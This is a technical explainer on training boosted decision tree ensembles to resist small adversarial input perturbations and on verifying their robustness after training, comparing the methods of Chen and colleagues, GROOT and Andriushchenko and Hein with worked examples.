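# Robust training of boosted decision trees against adversarial perturbations, compared with verification after training

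## What does it mean for a boosted tree ensemble to be robust?

A boosted tree ensemble is a machine-learning model that adds up the outputs of many decision trees, where each new tree reduces the errors of the trees before it. Engineers use these models mostly on tabular data, where each input is a row of numbers describing, for example, a bank transaction, a blood test or a record of network traffic. XGBoost is the best-known software for building them. According to *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), 17 of the 29 winning solutions published in 2015 on the blog of Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, used XGBoost.

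Boosted tree ensembles can be very accurate and still change their predictions when someone slightly alters the input. This matters wherever a person gains from a wrong prediction, as in fraud or malware detection. Robust training addresses the problem by building the trees so that small changes flip fewer predictions. Verification takes a trained model and proves, input by input, which predictions no small change can flip. Both approaches need precise definitions of a small change and an error, and both depend on how the trees compute their predictions.

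### From thresholds to a class

Each internal node of a decision tree holds one feature and one threshold. An input goes to the left child if its value for that feature is at or below the threshold, and to the right child otherwise. This repeats until the input reaches a leaf, which holds a number. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, describe each leaf as a box, because the conditions along the path to it fix an interval for every feature. All inputs inside the box get the same output. The training algorithm grows the tree greedily from the top. At each node it scores how well different features and thresholds separate the classes, keeps the best combination, and repeats the process at the two child nodes.

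An ensemble of $T$ trees computes

$$F(x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x),$$

and the sign of $F(x)$ gives the class, $+1$ or $-1$. If $y$ is the true label, the product $yF(x)$ is positive exactly when the model is right. This product is the margin.

Boosting adds the trees one at a time and leaves the earlier ones alone. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, use the exponential loss $\exp(-yF(x))$, which shows most plainly how a new tree $f_{T+1}$ depends on the old ones:

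$$\exp\big(-y\,(F(x)+f_{T+1}(x))\big)=\exp(-yF(x))\cdot\exp(-y f_{T+1}(x)).$$

The first factor is already fixed when the new tree is trained, so it acts as a weight on each input. An input with margin $-1$ has a weight of about 2.7 and one with margin $+1$ has a weight of about 0.37, so the new tree mostly fits the inputs that the current ensemble gets wrong. XGBoost uses a second-order approximation of the loss instead, but the additive scheme is the same.

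### Why a small change can flip the answer

A tree's output is constant inside each leaf's box and jumps at the boundaries. A tiny perturbation can therefore greatly change the output for an input just below a threshold, and the size of the jump does not depend on the size of the perturbation.

Ordinary training scores a split only by which training points fall on each side, so a threshold that barely clears the nearest point scores as well as one that clears it by a wide margin. Chen and colleagues give an example with ten points in a plane. Ordinary training would choose a horizontal split, which classifies eight of them correctly. But all ten points lie so close to that line that an attacker can move each one to the wrong side, reducing accuracy to zero. A vertical split classifies only seven correctly, and these stay correct under any attack within the same limits.

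Something similar happens on MNIST, a standard collection of scanned handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image. More than 80% of the pixel values are exactly 0 or 1. When Andriushchenko and Hein plotted the thresholds of an ordinary boosted ensemble that tells the digit 2 from the digit 6, nearly all of them were very close to 0 or 1. A threshold of 0.01, for example, separates blank paper from the faintest trace of ink, but changing a blank pixel by 0.02 crosses it. One such crossing will rarely change the predicted class, which depends on the sum of dozens of trees, but an attacker who can change every pixel at once can change the outputs of many trees together.

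### The perturbation budget and the two errors

The usual threat model gives the attacker full knowledge of the ensemble and lets them add a perturbation $\delta$ to the input, subject to

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_j|\delta_j|\le\varepsilon.$$

The attacker may change each feature of an input $x$ by at most $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. Researchers usually scale the features to run from 0 to 1, so $\varepsilon=0.1$ allows a shift of up to a tenth of each feature's range. The inputs the attacker can reach form a box around $x$. Each leaf of a tree also covers a box of inputs, so the attacker can reach a given leaf of a single tree exactly when the leaf's box overlaps the box around $x$.

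This model is crude in places, because a fraudster can alter some features and not others, and honest customers do not try to get their own payments flagged. *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2020) lets the user set a separate limit for each feature and restrict the attack to the malicious class. But most published results use a single $\varepsilon$ for all features and classes.

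For $n$ test inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the clean error is the share that the model gets wrong as they stand:

$$\text{clean error}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb 1\big[y_iF(x_i)\le 0\big].$$

The robust error replaces each margin with the lowest margin that the attacker can bring about:

$$\text{robust error}(\varepsilon)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb 1\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} y_iF(x_i+\delta)\le 0\Big].$$

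Here $\mathbb 1[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The attacker can leave the input unchanged, so the robust error is never lower than the clean error.

Clean error and robust error can differ greatly. On the MNIST task of telling 2s from 6s, Andriushchenko and Hein measured a clean error of 0.4% for the ordinary ensemble and a robust error of 89.6% at $\varepsilon=0.3$. The model misread about 8 of the 1,990 test images, and an attacker could make it misread nearly 1,800.

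Such a collapse does not happen on every dataset. Vos and Verwer trained ordinary single trees on fourteen datasets and attacked them at $\varepsilon=0.1$. On breast-cancer data, accuracy under attack was 34.1%, compared with 92.6% for a robustly trained tree. On data about forged banknotes, the figures were 93.0% and 94.3%. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) describes XGBoost as highly susceptible to a random-search attack that uses the model's scores, and attributes this weakness to the model's step-shaped output. Yet *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) reports that XGBoost and random-forest detectors of network intrusions still caught over 99% of attack traffic when it was perturbed at $\varepsilon=0.5$ by a search designed for trees. An exact solver unexpectedly confirmed that the models were robust within the permitted perturbations. Those detectors also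 have step-shaped outputs, so the steps make fragility possible, but whether it appears depends on the data and on where the thresholds fall relative to the data.

### Attacks, certified bounds and the exact value

Computing the robust error requires finding the minimum in the formula above for every test input. This problem is NP-complete for ensembles, so no known method solves it quickly for every ensemble, and people often compute a lower or upper bound on the error instead.

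An attack gives a lower bound on the robust error by searching for a perturbation that makes the margin zero or negative. If the search succeeds, the model is not robust at that input, and anyone can confirm this by running the model on the altered input. A failed search doesn't prove robustness, because a better search might have succeeded. The lower bound is the share of inputs that the model already misclassifies or that the attack causes it to misclassify.

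A certified bound errs in the other direction. The simplest version, the tree-by-tree bound, takes the worst output that each tree can produce within the budget and adds these up:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} y f_t(x+\delta)\;\le\;\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} yF(x+\delta).$$

On the left-hand side, each tree may face a different perturbation, but a real attacker must use the same one for all trees. If the left-hand side is positive, the prediction is proven safe. Otherwise, the input may still be safe, but we count it as an error. The share of inputs counted as errors is therefore an upper limit on the robust error.

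Exact verification settles every input one way or the other and so gives the robust error itself.

A small invented ensemble shows how the figures separate. It has two features, a budget of $\varepsilon=0.1$ and three decision stumps, which are trees with a single split:

- $f_1=-1$ if $x_1\le 0.45$, otherwise $+2$
- $f_2=+2$ if $x_1\le 0.55$, otherwise $-1$
- $f_3=0$ if $x_2\le 0.5$, otherwise $-3$

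This example uses a weak attack that changes one feature at a time. For each of ten test inputs, the table gives the margin before any change, the lowest margin the attack finds, the lowest margin in the whole box, and the tree-by-tree sum.

| Input | $(x_1,x_2)$ | Label | Unaltered | Attack | Exact minimum | Tree by tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.2, 0.2) | +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (0.8, 0.2) | +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
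| 3 | (0.8, 0.3) | +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | (0.2, 0.8) | −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | (0.8, 0.8) | −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | (0.5, 0.2) | +1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 7 | (0.5, 0.45) | +1 | 4 | 1 | −2 | −5 |
| 8 | (0.2, 0.45) | +1 | 1 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 9 | (0.4, 0.8) | −1 | 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 10 | (0.7, 0.9) | +1 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| **Share at or below zero** | | | **10%** | **30%** | **40%** | **50%** |

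The attack misses only input 7. Moving $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone lowers the margin by three points, and the sum falls below zero only when both move. Input 6 is safe, but the bound cannot prove it. The worst output of $f_1$ requires $x_1$ to be at or below 0.45, and the worst output of $f_2$ requires $x_1$ to be above 0.55, so no single input can produce both.

Real gaps can be much wider. For an ordinary ensemble that tells the digit 1 from the digit 5, again at $\varepsilon=0.3$, Andriushchenko and Hein found an error of 59.1% under attack, an exact robust error of 90.7% and a certified upper bound of 96.0%. The attack alone would suggest that about 41% of images were safe, when only 9.3% were. For 2 against 6, the same attack matched the exact robust error of 89.6%, but the bound was 100% and therefore useless. It is impossible to tell from the attack result or the bound alone how far it is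 from the exact error.

Some papers report distances instead of error rates, which reverses the direction of the limits that attacks and verifiers give. Chen and colleagues, in their verification paper, define the minimal adversarial perturbation as the smallest change that alters the class of a given input. An attack gives an upper limit on that distance, and a verifier gives either a lower limit or the distance itself.

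### The constant predictor

No perturbation can change the prediction of a model that answers $+1$ to every input. Its robust error therefore equals its clean error at every budget, and both equal the share of inputs labeled $-1$, which is three out of ten, or 30%, in the table above. The three-stump ensemble has a lower clean error of 10%, but its robust error is 40%, which is worse than always predicting the more common class.

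A robust error is hard to interpret without the error of a constant predictor for comparison. Always answering "2" on the MNIST task would be wrong about half the time, so an ordinary ensemble with a robust error of 89.6% does much worse under attack than a constant predictor.

The comparison also shows when a budget is too large. If the boxes around two inputs with different labels overlap, no model can be right throughout both. As $\varepsilon$ grows, more boxes overlap, and Vos and Verwer (2021), in *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, note that beyond some $\varepsilon$ the best possible model always predicts the majority class. They found that this had already happened at $\varepsilon=0.1$ on a dataset about blood donors. In 2020 they had reported that ordinary trees and two kinds of robust tree all had 76.9% accuracy under attack on this dataset, and explained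 the tie by features whose values lie far apart. The later finding suggests instead that robust training could improve almost nothing at this budget.

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) defines adversarial accuracy as the share of inputs whose prediction no permitted perturbation changes, whether or not that prediction is correct. Taken literally, this gives a constant predictor a perfect score, and it gives the ensemble in the table 70% instead of 60%, because input 10 is wrong but stable. Under the definition of robust error above, a stable wrong answer is still an error.

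### Changing a model and measuring one

Verification does not change the model. A solver can run for a week on the ordinary MNIST ensemble, and the robust error will still be 89.6%, though the owner will now know that number and which images are safe. Robust training produces a different model, with different thresholds and leaf values. It usually aims for a low robust error on the training data, and the robust error on new inputs is unknown until someone measures it.

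Training and verification are therefore separate steps. Gerlach and colleagues choose a budget, train the model, and then certify it. The training budget can differ from the verification budget. In their experiments, they fixed the verification budget first and tuned the training budget along with the model's other settings.

A proof also holds for only one model and one input. A robust error measured on 1,990 test images is therefore an estimate of the robust error on future images, like an ordinary test error. Anyone who retrains an ensemble to make it more robust has to verify the new one from the beginning.

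## How can the choice of splits take an attacker into account?

Ordinary training scores every candidate split and keeps the best one. The most direct way to account for an attacker is to change this score, as Chen and colleagues did in 2019. Their method still grows trees greedily, but it scores each candidate split as if an attacker had already moved the training points near its threshold.

### The ambiguity set and the robust score

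Take a node that holds a set $I$ of training points, and a candidate split on feature $j$ at threshold $\eta$. The split looks at one feature, so changes to the other features cannot move a point to the other side. An attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can push a point across only if its value for feature $j$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of the threshold. These points form the ambiguity set:

$$\Delta I=\{\,i\in I:\ \eta-\varepsilon\le x_i^{(j)}\le\eta+\varepsilon\,\}.$$

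If $S(j,\eta,I)$ is the ordinary score of the split, the robust score is the lowest value that the attacker can force:

$$RS(j,\eta,I)=\min_{I'}\,S(j,\eta,I').$$

Here $I'$ ranges over every dataset that the attacker can produce by moving each point in $I$ within its own budget. The training algorithm then chooses the feature and threshold with the highest robust score, which is the same as ordinary training when $\varepsilon=0$.

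The minimum is hard to compute because each ambiguous point can end up on the left or on the right, which gives the attacker $2^{|\Delta I|}$ possible arrangements. That is about a million for 20 ambiguous points and about $10^{30}$ for 100. Finding the worst arrangement is a 0-1 integer problem, and Chen and colleagues point out that such problems are NP-hard in general. The training algorithm would also have to solve a new one for every feature and every threshold at every node. One of their datasets, HIGGS, has 10.5 million training points and 28 features, so the root of the first tree could require up to 294 million of these problems.

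### Four cases instead of the exact minimum

To see how Chen and colleagues get around this in XGBoost, it helps to know where XGBoost's ordinary score comes from. For each training point $i$, let $g_i$ and $h_i$ be the first and second derivatives of its loss with respect to the ensemble's current output. Suppose a new leaf adds the value $w$ to the output for every point that it contains. The loss in that leaf, including a penalty $\lambda$ on large leaf values, then changes by approximately

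$$Gw+\tfrac12(H+\lambda)w^2,$$

where $G$ and $H$ are the sums of $g_i$ and $h_i$ over the leaf. This expression is lowest at $w=-G/(H+\lambda)$, where it equals $-\tfrac12G^2/(H+\lambda)$. A split replaces one leaf with two, so its score is the reduction in loss that the two new leaves bring beyond what the old one achieved:

$$S=\frac12\left[\frac{G_L^2}{H_L+\lambda}+\frac{G_R^2}{H_R+\lambda}-\frac{G^2}{H+\lambda}\right]-\gamma.$$

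The subscripts $L$ and $R$ stand for the left and right child, and $\gamma$ is a fixed charge for each additional leaf.

Chen and colleagues evaluate this formula for only four arrangements of the ambiguous points and take the lowest result as the robust score:

- every point stays where it is
- every ambiguous point goes to the right
- every ambiguous point goes to the left
- the ambiguous points on the two sides swap places

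Scoring all four arrangements requires only the sums of $g_i$ and $h_i$ over the points safely on the left, those safely on the right, and the ambiguous points on each side. The algorithm can update these sums as it scans the sorted feature values, so the computation per threshold does not grow with the number of ambiguous points. Because the unaltered arrangement is one of the four, the robust score cannot exceed the ordinary one. Chen and colleagues suggest that this makes splitting more conservative and so acts as a mild form of regularisation.

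A small invented dataset shows the effect. It has four training points from class $+1$ and four from class $-1$, and the algorithm is about to make the first split of the first tree. The model uses logistic loss, $\ln(1+\exp(-yF))$, and its output so far is 0 for every point, so the gradient is $-0.5$ for class $+1$ and $+0.5$ for class $-1$, and every second derivative is 0.25. The settings are $\lambda=1$, $\gamma=0$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. The gradients in the parent node sum to zero, so the parent's term in the formula is zero.

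A threshold of 0.5 on feature A separates the classes perfectly, because every point in class $-1$ has the value 0.45 and every point in class $+1$ has 0.55. Each child has $G=\pm2$ and $H=1$, so $G^2/(H+\lambda)=2$, and the score of the split is $\tfrac12(2+2)=2$.

Feature B is less accurate. Three points from class $-1$ and one from class $+1$ have the value 0.2, and the other four points have 0.8. With the threshold again at 0.5, each child has $G=\pm1$ and $H=1$, so the score is $\tfrac12(0.5+0.5)=0.5$.

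| What the attacker does | Score of feature A | Score of feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 0.5 |
| Moves all ambiguous points right | 0 | 0.5 |
| Moves all ambiguous points left | 0 | 0.5 |
| Swaps the ambiguous points | 2 | 0.5 |
| **Robust score (lowest of the four)** | **0** | **0.5** |

On feature A, all eight points are ambiguous. If the attacker pushes them all into one child, their gradients cancel out and the other child is empty, so the split doesn't reduce the loss. On feature B, the attacker can't move any point across the threshold, so the four cases are identical. Ordinary training picks A, which classifies all eight points correctly without an attack but none under attack. Robust training picks B, which classifies six correctly in both situations.

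Chen and colleagues released this method as a modified version of XGBoost. According to Ecosyste.ms' *robusttrees* page, which reproduces the documentation, the user switches it on with the setting `robust_exact` and supplies one budget for all features. The word "exact" matches the name of XGBoost's `exact` mode, which tries every threshold, and does not mean that the code finds the exact worst case. The robust mode has no rule for missing values, because a perturbation from "missing" to a number has no clear size, and the documentation advises users to replace them with zeros.

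### What the four cases miss

The worst arrangement is not always one of the four. Suppose a third feature, C, has one point from class $-1$ at 0.2, three from class $-1$ at 0.45, three from class $+1$ at 0.55 and one from class $+1$ at 0.8. With the threshold at 0.5, the unaltered score is again 2. Pushing all six ambiguous points to one side lowers it to about 0.15, and swapping them lowers it to 0.5, so the four-case robust score is 0.15. But an attacker can lower the score further by moving the three ambiguous points from class $-1$ to the right and only one point from class $+1$ to the left. The left child then holds one point from each class and the right child three from each, so the score is 0.

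The approximation can make a split look safer than it is, but never less safe, because the lowest of four values cannot be below the lowest of all possible values. A high robust score therefore proves nothing about the finished tree. Andriushchenko and Hein made this criticism in the same year, writing that the approximation came "without any guarantees". Chen and colleagues claim no guarantees; they call it a rough approximation and defend it by its results. On all eleven datasets where they tested boosted ensembles, attacks needed larger perturbations, on average, to fool the robust model than the ordinary one.

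The swapped case for feature A shows another problem, which computing the exact minimum would not remove. After the swap, every point from class $-1$ is on the right and every point from class $+1$ is on the left, yet the score is still 2. This is because the formula uses the best leaf values for whatever points are in each child. For the swapped points, these values are $+1$ on the left and $-1$ on the right, and with them the tree would classify every point correctly.

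The leaf values of a deployed tree stay fixed after an attack. Training on the unaltered points gives the split on feature A leaf values of $-1$ on the left and $+1$ on the right, and an attacker who then swaps the points makes the tree misclassify all eight. If we recompute the reduction in loss with these leaf values, each leaf contributes $-(2+1)=-3$. The score of the swapped arrangement is therefore $-6$ instead of 2, which means the loss is much higher than it would be with no split.

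For a given split, with $\mathcal L$ as the penalised loss over the node's points, the two orders of play compare as follows:

$$\max_{I'}\ \min_{w_L,w_R}\ \mathcal L(w_L,w_R;I')\ \le\ \min_{w_L,w_R}\ \max_{I'}\ \mathcal L(w_L,w_R;I').$$

The left side is the max-min problem behind the robust score, where the attacker moves first and the leaf values are chosen in response. The right side is the min-max problem that applies to a deployed model, where the leaf values are set first and the attacker responds to them. Whoever moves last has the advantage, so the left side can understate the loss under attack but cannot overstate it. Andriushchenko and Hein warn in a footnote to their objective that the order matters.

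The wrong order does no harm on feature A, because other arrangements bring the score down to 0 anyway, but it does harm on feature C. Chen and colleagues changed only the calculation of split scores in XGBoost, so the leaf values still come from the ordinary formula. If C were the only feature available, the algorithm would accept the split, because its score of 0.15 is above zero, and would again set the leaves to $-1$ and $+1$. An attacker could then make the tree misclassify six of the eight points, and the reduction in loss would be $-4$. The best leaf values to fix in advance for this split are both 0, which is equivalent to not splitting.

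Other methods get the order right for single trees. *Treant* (2019) describes an algorithm that looks for the two leaf values of a split together, while assuming that the attacker sends each point within reach to whichever child gives it the greater loss. In one of its examples the leaf values are $-1.5$ and $1.6$, and a point that satisfies the test at the root still counts towards the right-hand leaf, because the attacker can push it there. The algorithm is slow because it needs a numerical solver and a list of all possible attacks. Vos and Verwer's 2021 work on optimal trees goes further by using a loss that simply counts errors. A point then counts as an error if any leaf within the attacker's reach has the wrong class, so the attacker's choice drops out of the formula. The min-max problem for a single classification tree becomes one minimisation that a combinatorial solver can handle.

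Boosting is harder to make robust than a single tree, because the XGBoost score computes each $g_i$ and $h_i$ from the earlier trees' output at the unaltered point. An attacker who moves a point across the new threshold also changes the input to the earlier trees, and may change their outputs. The robust score does not account for this effect, whereas Andriushchenko and Hein's method includes a bound on it in the loss.

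### GROOT: finding the worst case by counting

Vos and Verwer introduced GROOT, short for Growing Robust Trees, in 2020. It keeps the worst-case split score but replaces XGBoost's formula with Gini impurity, a standard score for classification trees. If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the shares of the two classes in a child, its impurity is $1-p_0^2-p_1^2$, which is 0 for a pure child and 0.5 for an even mixture. The score of a split is the average impurity of its two children, weighted by their sizes. The training algorithm chooses splits to keep this average low, while the attacker tries to raise it.

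Gini impurity depends only on how many points of each class are in each child, so the attacker only has to choose how many ambiguous points from class 0 go left ($m_0$) and how many from class 1 ($m_1$), rather than decide about each point separately. Chen and colleagues had already used this for single trees. They proved that the attacker lowers a split's value by bringing the shares of the two classes on the left closer together, and they searched for the best pair by stepping through the ambiguous points. But that search takes time proportional to the number of points, and the algorithm has to repeat it at every threshold.

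Vos and Verwer replaced the search with a formula. They treated $m_0$ and $m_1$ as continuous and proved that the weighted impurity is concave in them, so wherever both derivatives are zero, the impurity is at its maximum. The solutions form a straight line. If $l_0$ and $l_1$ are the numbers of points safely on the left, and $N_0$ and $N_1$ are the class totals in the node, the equation of the line simplifies to

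$$\frac{l_0+m_0}{N_0}=\frac{l_1+m_1}{N_1}.$$

The attacker does the most harm by sending the same share of each class to the left, because each child then has the same mixture of classes as the parent. All such arrangements are equally bad for the split, so GROOT takes the one closest to the unaltered arrangement, which requires the fewest moves, and rounds its counts to whole numbers. This takes a few arithmetic operations, regardless of how many points are ambiguous. The slowest step is sorting the feature values, so training time grows with the number of points $n$ as $n\log n$, the same rate as for ordinary trees.

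On the invented dataset, the ordinary impurity is 0 for features A and C and 0.375 for feature B. GROOT's worst-case impurity is 0.5 for both A and C, because the attacker can leave each child with two points from each class. For B it remains 0.375. GROOT therefore picks B, like the four-case method, and its score for C also shows that C is worthless under attack.

This score is close to the exact criterion of Chen and colleagues but does not always equal it, although *Decision Tree Learning* (Vos, 2025) describes the two as equivalent. When the line misses the range of moves open to the attacker, the 2020 paper cuts $m_0$ and $m_1$ back to their limits separately, which can understate the worst case. For example, suppose a node has ten points from each class, with five from class 0 and three from class 1 safely on the left, four from class 0 on the left but ambiguous, and one from class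 1 on the right but ambiguous. This method gives an impurity of 0.480, while the true worst case is 0.495. The gap is small, but GROOT, like the four-case method, chooses splits by a heuristic and does not certify them.

GROOT also tests more thresholds than Chen and colleagues, who use the midpoints between neighbouring feature values. Under attack, it also matters which points can cross a threshold, and this changes one budget above and below each feature value. Suppose three points from one class have the value 0.40, one from the other class has 0.55, and the budget is 0.1. All four points can cross the midpoint, 0.475, but only the point at 0.55 can cross a threshold of 0.50. GROOT therefore tests each feature value as well as that value plus and minus the budget, which gives up to $3n$ thresholds per feature.

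After choosing a split, GROOT passes the attacked points to the children instead of the original ones. It picks at random which ambiguous points to move. Vos and Verwer chose random selection because moving the points closest to the threshold, for example, could bias the data further down the tree if those points also resemble one another in other features. As a result, two runs with different random seeds can produce different trees.

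Gini impurity has the same weakness as the XGBoost score, because both assume the attacker moves before the leaf predictions are set. If the attacker swaps all the points on feature A, both children are pure and the impurity is 0. GROOT partly makes up for this by basing its leaf predictions on the points as the attacker has arranged them, whereas the modified XGBoost bases them on the unaltered data. Vos notes that greedy splitting works well in practice but has no proven bound on the quality of the whole tree.

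Vos and Verwer's experiments also give an idea of how much accuracy under attack is lost by using the four-case shortcut. They ran a Gini version of it in GROOT's own code, changing only the score function, as PyPI's *GROOT* page confirms. In the 2020 paper, the shortcut's trees scored about 2% lower in accuracy under attack than GROOT's. In the 2021 version, which used nearly the same datasets but budgets between 0.05 and 0.3 instead of 0.1 throughout, the gap was about 7%. Both figures are for single trees, and the loss in a boosted ensemble could be larger or smaller.

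### Limits for each feature, and attackers who don't attack

GROOT gives each feature a pair of limits, the first on how far the attacker can decrease it and the second on how far they can increase it. The pair $(0,0)$ means the attacker cannot change the feature, and $(0,\infty)$ means they can raise it by any amount but not lower it. These limits change the ambiguity set but not how GROOT scores splits. If the attacker can only raise a feature, only points to the left of the threshold can be ambiguous.

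The formula is simpler if the attacker can move only malicious points. If class 1 is malicious, no class 0 point moves, so $m_0$ is zero and the equation above gives $m_1$ directly. Chen and colleagues mentioned that each feature could have its own budget, but their released code accepts only one budget for all features, as its documentation shows.

The 2020 paper adds a setting, $\rho$, for the share of ambiguous points that the attacker moves. It is meant to avoid giving up accuracy to defend against attacks that most people will never attempt. In malware detection, for example, only some malware writers will rewrite their code to evade a detector. GROOT returns a share $1-\rho$ of the ambiguous points to their original sides and lets the attacker move the rest.

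With $\rho=0.25$, the attacker can move one point per class on feature A. The attacker does best by swapping these two, which leaves three points from one class and one from the other in each child. The impurity is then 0.375, the same as for feature B. At any lower $\rho$, the split would use A, because attacks would be too rare to justify choosing the less accurate B. Vos and Verwer set $\rho$ to 1 in their experiments, so they did not test how well the trade-off works. The algorithm in Vos's thesis, which reprints the 2021 text, no longer includes $\rho$.

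### Why GROOT does not produce boosted ensembles

GROOT trains single classification trees and, since the 2021 version, random forests. Vos and Verwer could extend it to forests because the closed formula is fast enough to train many trees. Training draws a random sample of the data for each tree and a random selection of features for each split, and the forest averages the trees' predictions. This requires no new theory, because no tree depends on the others and each can be an ordinary GROOT tree.

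Each boosted tree depends on the trees before it. Boosted trees are also regression trees, with numbers in their leaves instead of classes, and GROOT does not support regression trees. In the 2020 paper, Vos and Verwer left both regression and gradient boosting to future work.

GROOT's formula can rely on counts because all points from the same class are interchangeable. In the invented dataset this also holds for the XGBoost score, since every point in a class has the same gradient, which made the exact minimum for feature C easy to find. But this is only true of the first tree. After that, the ensemble predicts some points better than others, so gradients differ within a class. It then matters *which* points the attacker moves and not just how many, so two numbers no longer describe the attack, and finding the exact minimum again requires solving the 0-1 problem.

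## How can boosting minimise a proven limit on the worst-case loss?

GROOT and the modified XGBoost choose splits by heuristic scores, so neither guarantees that a new tree makes the training points harder to attack. Andriushchenko and Hein instead compute the highest loss an attacker can cause at each training point, or a proven upper limit on it. They choose each new stump or tree to lower the total of these values across the training points, with leaf values fixed before the attacker responds.

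The exponential loss $L(m)=\exp(-m)$ falls as the margin $m$ rises, so the attacker causes the highest loss by causing the lowest margin:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(yF(x+\delta)\big)=L\Big(\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} yF(x+\delta)\Big).$$

This also holds for logistic loss and any other loss that always falls as the margin rises. The remaining problem is to find the lowest margin within the budget. A fast exact method exists for ensembles of stumps. For deeper trees the problem is NP-complete, and Andriushchenko and Hein use the tree-by-tree bound instead.

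### The exact worst case for stumps

A stump compares one feature $x_j$ with a threshold $b$. Its output is $w_l$ below the threshold and $w_l+w_r$ at or above it, so the right-hand weight $w_r$ is the jump in the output when $x_j$ crosses the threshold. If $S_k$ is the set of stumps that use feature $k$, then

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} yF(x+\delta)=\sum_{k}\ \min_{|\delta_k|\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_{s\in S_k} y f_s(x_k+\delta_k).$$

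Here the minimum of the sum equals the sum of the minimums, which is usually only a lower limit. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker can change each feature by the full allowed amount regardless of changes to the others, and each stump reads only one feature. The attacker can therefore find the worst value of each feature separately and apply all of these values in a single perturbation.

Each one-dimensional sum is a step function. The algorithm starts at $x_k-\varepsilon$, moves right, adds $y w_r$ to a running total whenever it passes a threshold, and records the lowest total. Sorting the thresholds is the slowest step, so an ensemble of $T$ stumps takes time proportional to $T\log T$ per input.

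Suppose an input of class $+1$ has $x=0.5$ and the budget is 0.2, so the attacker can move $x$ to any value from 0.3 to 0.7. Two stumps use this feature. Stump 1 outputs $-1$ when $x<0.4$ and $+2$ otherwise. Stump 2 outputs $+2$ when $x<0.6$ and $-1$ otherwise.

| Value of $x$ after the attack | Stump 1 | Stump 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to just below 0.4 | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| 0.4 to just below 0.6 | +2 | +2 | +4 |
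| 0.6 to 0.7 | +2 | −1 | +1 |

The running total starts at $+1$, rises by 3 at the first threshold and falls by 3 at the second. The lowest sum is $+1$, so the input is safe. The tree-by-tree bound is the sum of each stump's worst output, $-1-1=-2$, so it cannot certify the input. No value of $x$ in the table produces both of those outputs.

The difference also matters during training, because boosting computes each input's weight from its margin. The exact worst-case loss of this input is $\exp(-1)\approx0.37$, while the bound gives $\exp(2)\approx7.4$. An algorithm that trains on the bound would give this safe input about twenty times the weight it should have when fitting the next stump.

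The exact method also finds the smallest perturbation that changes a prediction. As the budget grows, the lowest margin can change only when another threshold comes within reach, so the method only has to try the distances to the $T$ thresholds in increasing order. This takes time proportional to $T^2\log T$.

### Adding a stump

To add a stump on feature $j$ with threshold $b$, the algorithm first computes the minima for all other features. The new stump does not affect them, so for training point $i$ they add up to a constant $c_i$. On feature $j$ the attacker can stay below $b$ or go above it. Let $h_l$ and $h_r$ be the lowest sums that the existing stumps on this feature can produce on the two sides. The lowest margin of the enlarged ensemble is then

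$$c_i+y_iw_l+\min\big(h_l,\ h_r+y_iw_r\big),$$

where only one of the two terms applies if the attacker cannot reach both sides.

This formula accounts for how the new stump interacts with the old ones. In the two-stump example, a third stump with its threshold at 0.5 would have $h_l=h_r=1$, because the attacker can bring the old sum down to 1 on either side. The XGBoost score uses only the old output at the unaltered point, where the margin is 4.

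For each feature, the algorithm tries up to $2n$ thresholds, where $n$ is the number of training points. Each threshold lies just outside the range within which an attacker can move one of the points. If neighbouring thresholds give the same loss, the algorithm picks the midpoint between them. In the previous section's dataset, the points have values of 0.2 and 0.8 on feature B. Every threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 is equally good at $\varepsilon=0.1$, so the algorithm picks 0.5.

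### The tree-by-tree bound as a training objective

Sorting by feature no longer works at depth two, because a leaf depends on several features and the same feature can matter in many trees. Andriushchenko and Hein therefore find the minimum for each tree separately and add the results, $\tilde G(x,y)=\sum_t\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} yf_t(x+\delta)$. This sum never exceeds the true lowest margin.

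Finding one tree's worst output only requires a look at the leaves that the attacker can reach, so the time grows with the number of leaves. A lower limit on the margin gives an upper limit on the loss. If $f$ is the next tree, then

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(y(F+f)(x+\delta)\big)\ \le\ L\Big(\tilde G(x,y)+\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}yf(x+\delta)\Big).$$

The new tree does not affect $\tilde G$, so the algorithm can store $\tilde G$ as one number per training point and add each tree's worst-case output once that tree is finished. With exponential loss, the right-hand side splits into two factors, as in ordinary boosting, but the weight of a point is $\exp(-\tilde G)$ instead of $\exp(-yF)$. A point that the model classifies correctly but without a guarantee of robustness therefore gets a high weight.

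The method needs an upper bound on the loss, so it cannot use XGBoost's second-order approximation, which can fall below the true loss.

The slack in the bound can grow with every tree, as the two stumps show. But slack also adds to the training loss, so training favours trees whose worst outputs can occur together. In Andriushchenko and Hein's experiments, the bound on ensembles trained this way was close to the exact robust error.

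### The sign of the right-hand weight

The algorithm builds each tree greedily from the top. At each node, it fits one stump to all the training points that an attacker can move there, so a point near a threshold goes into both children. GROOT instead assigns each point to one side.

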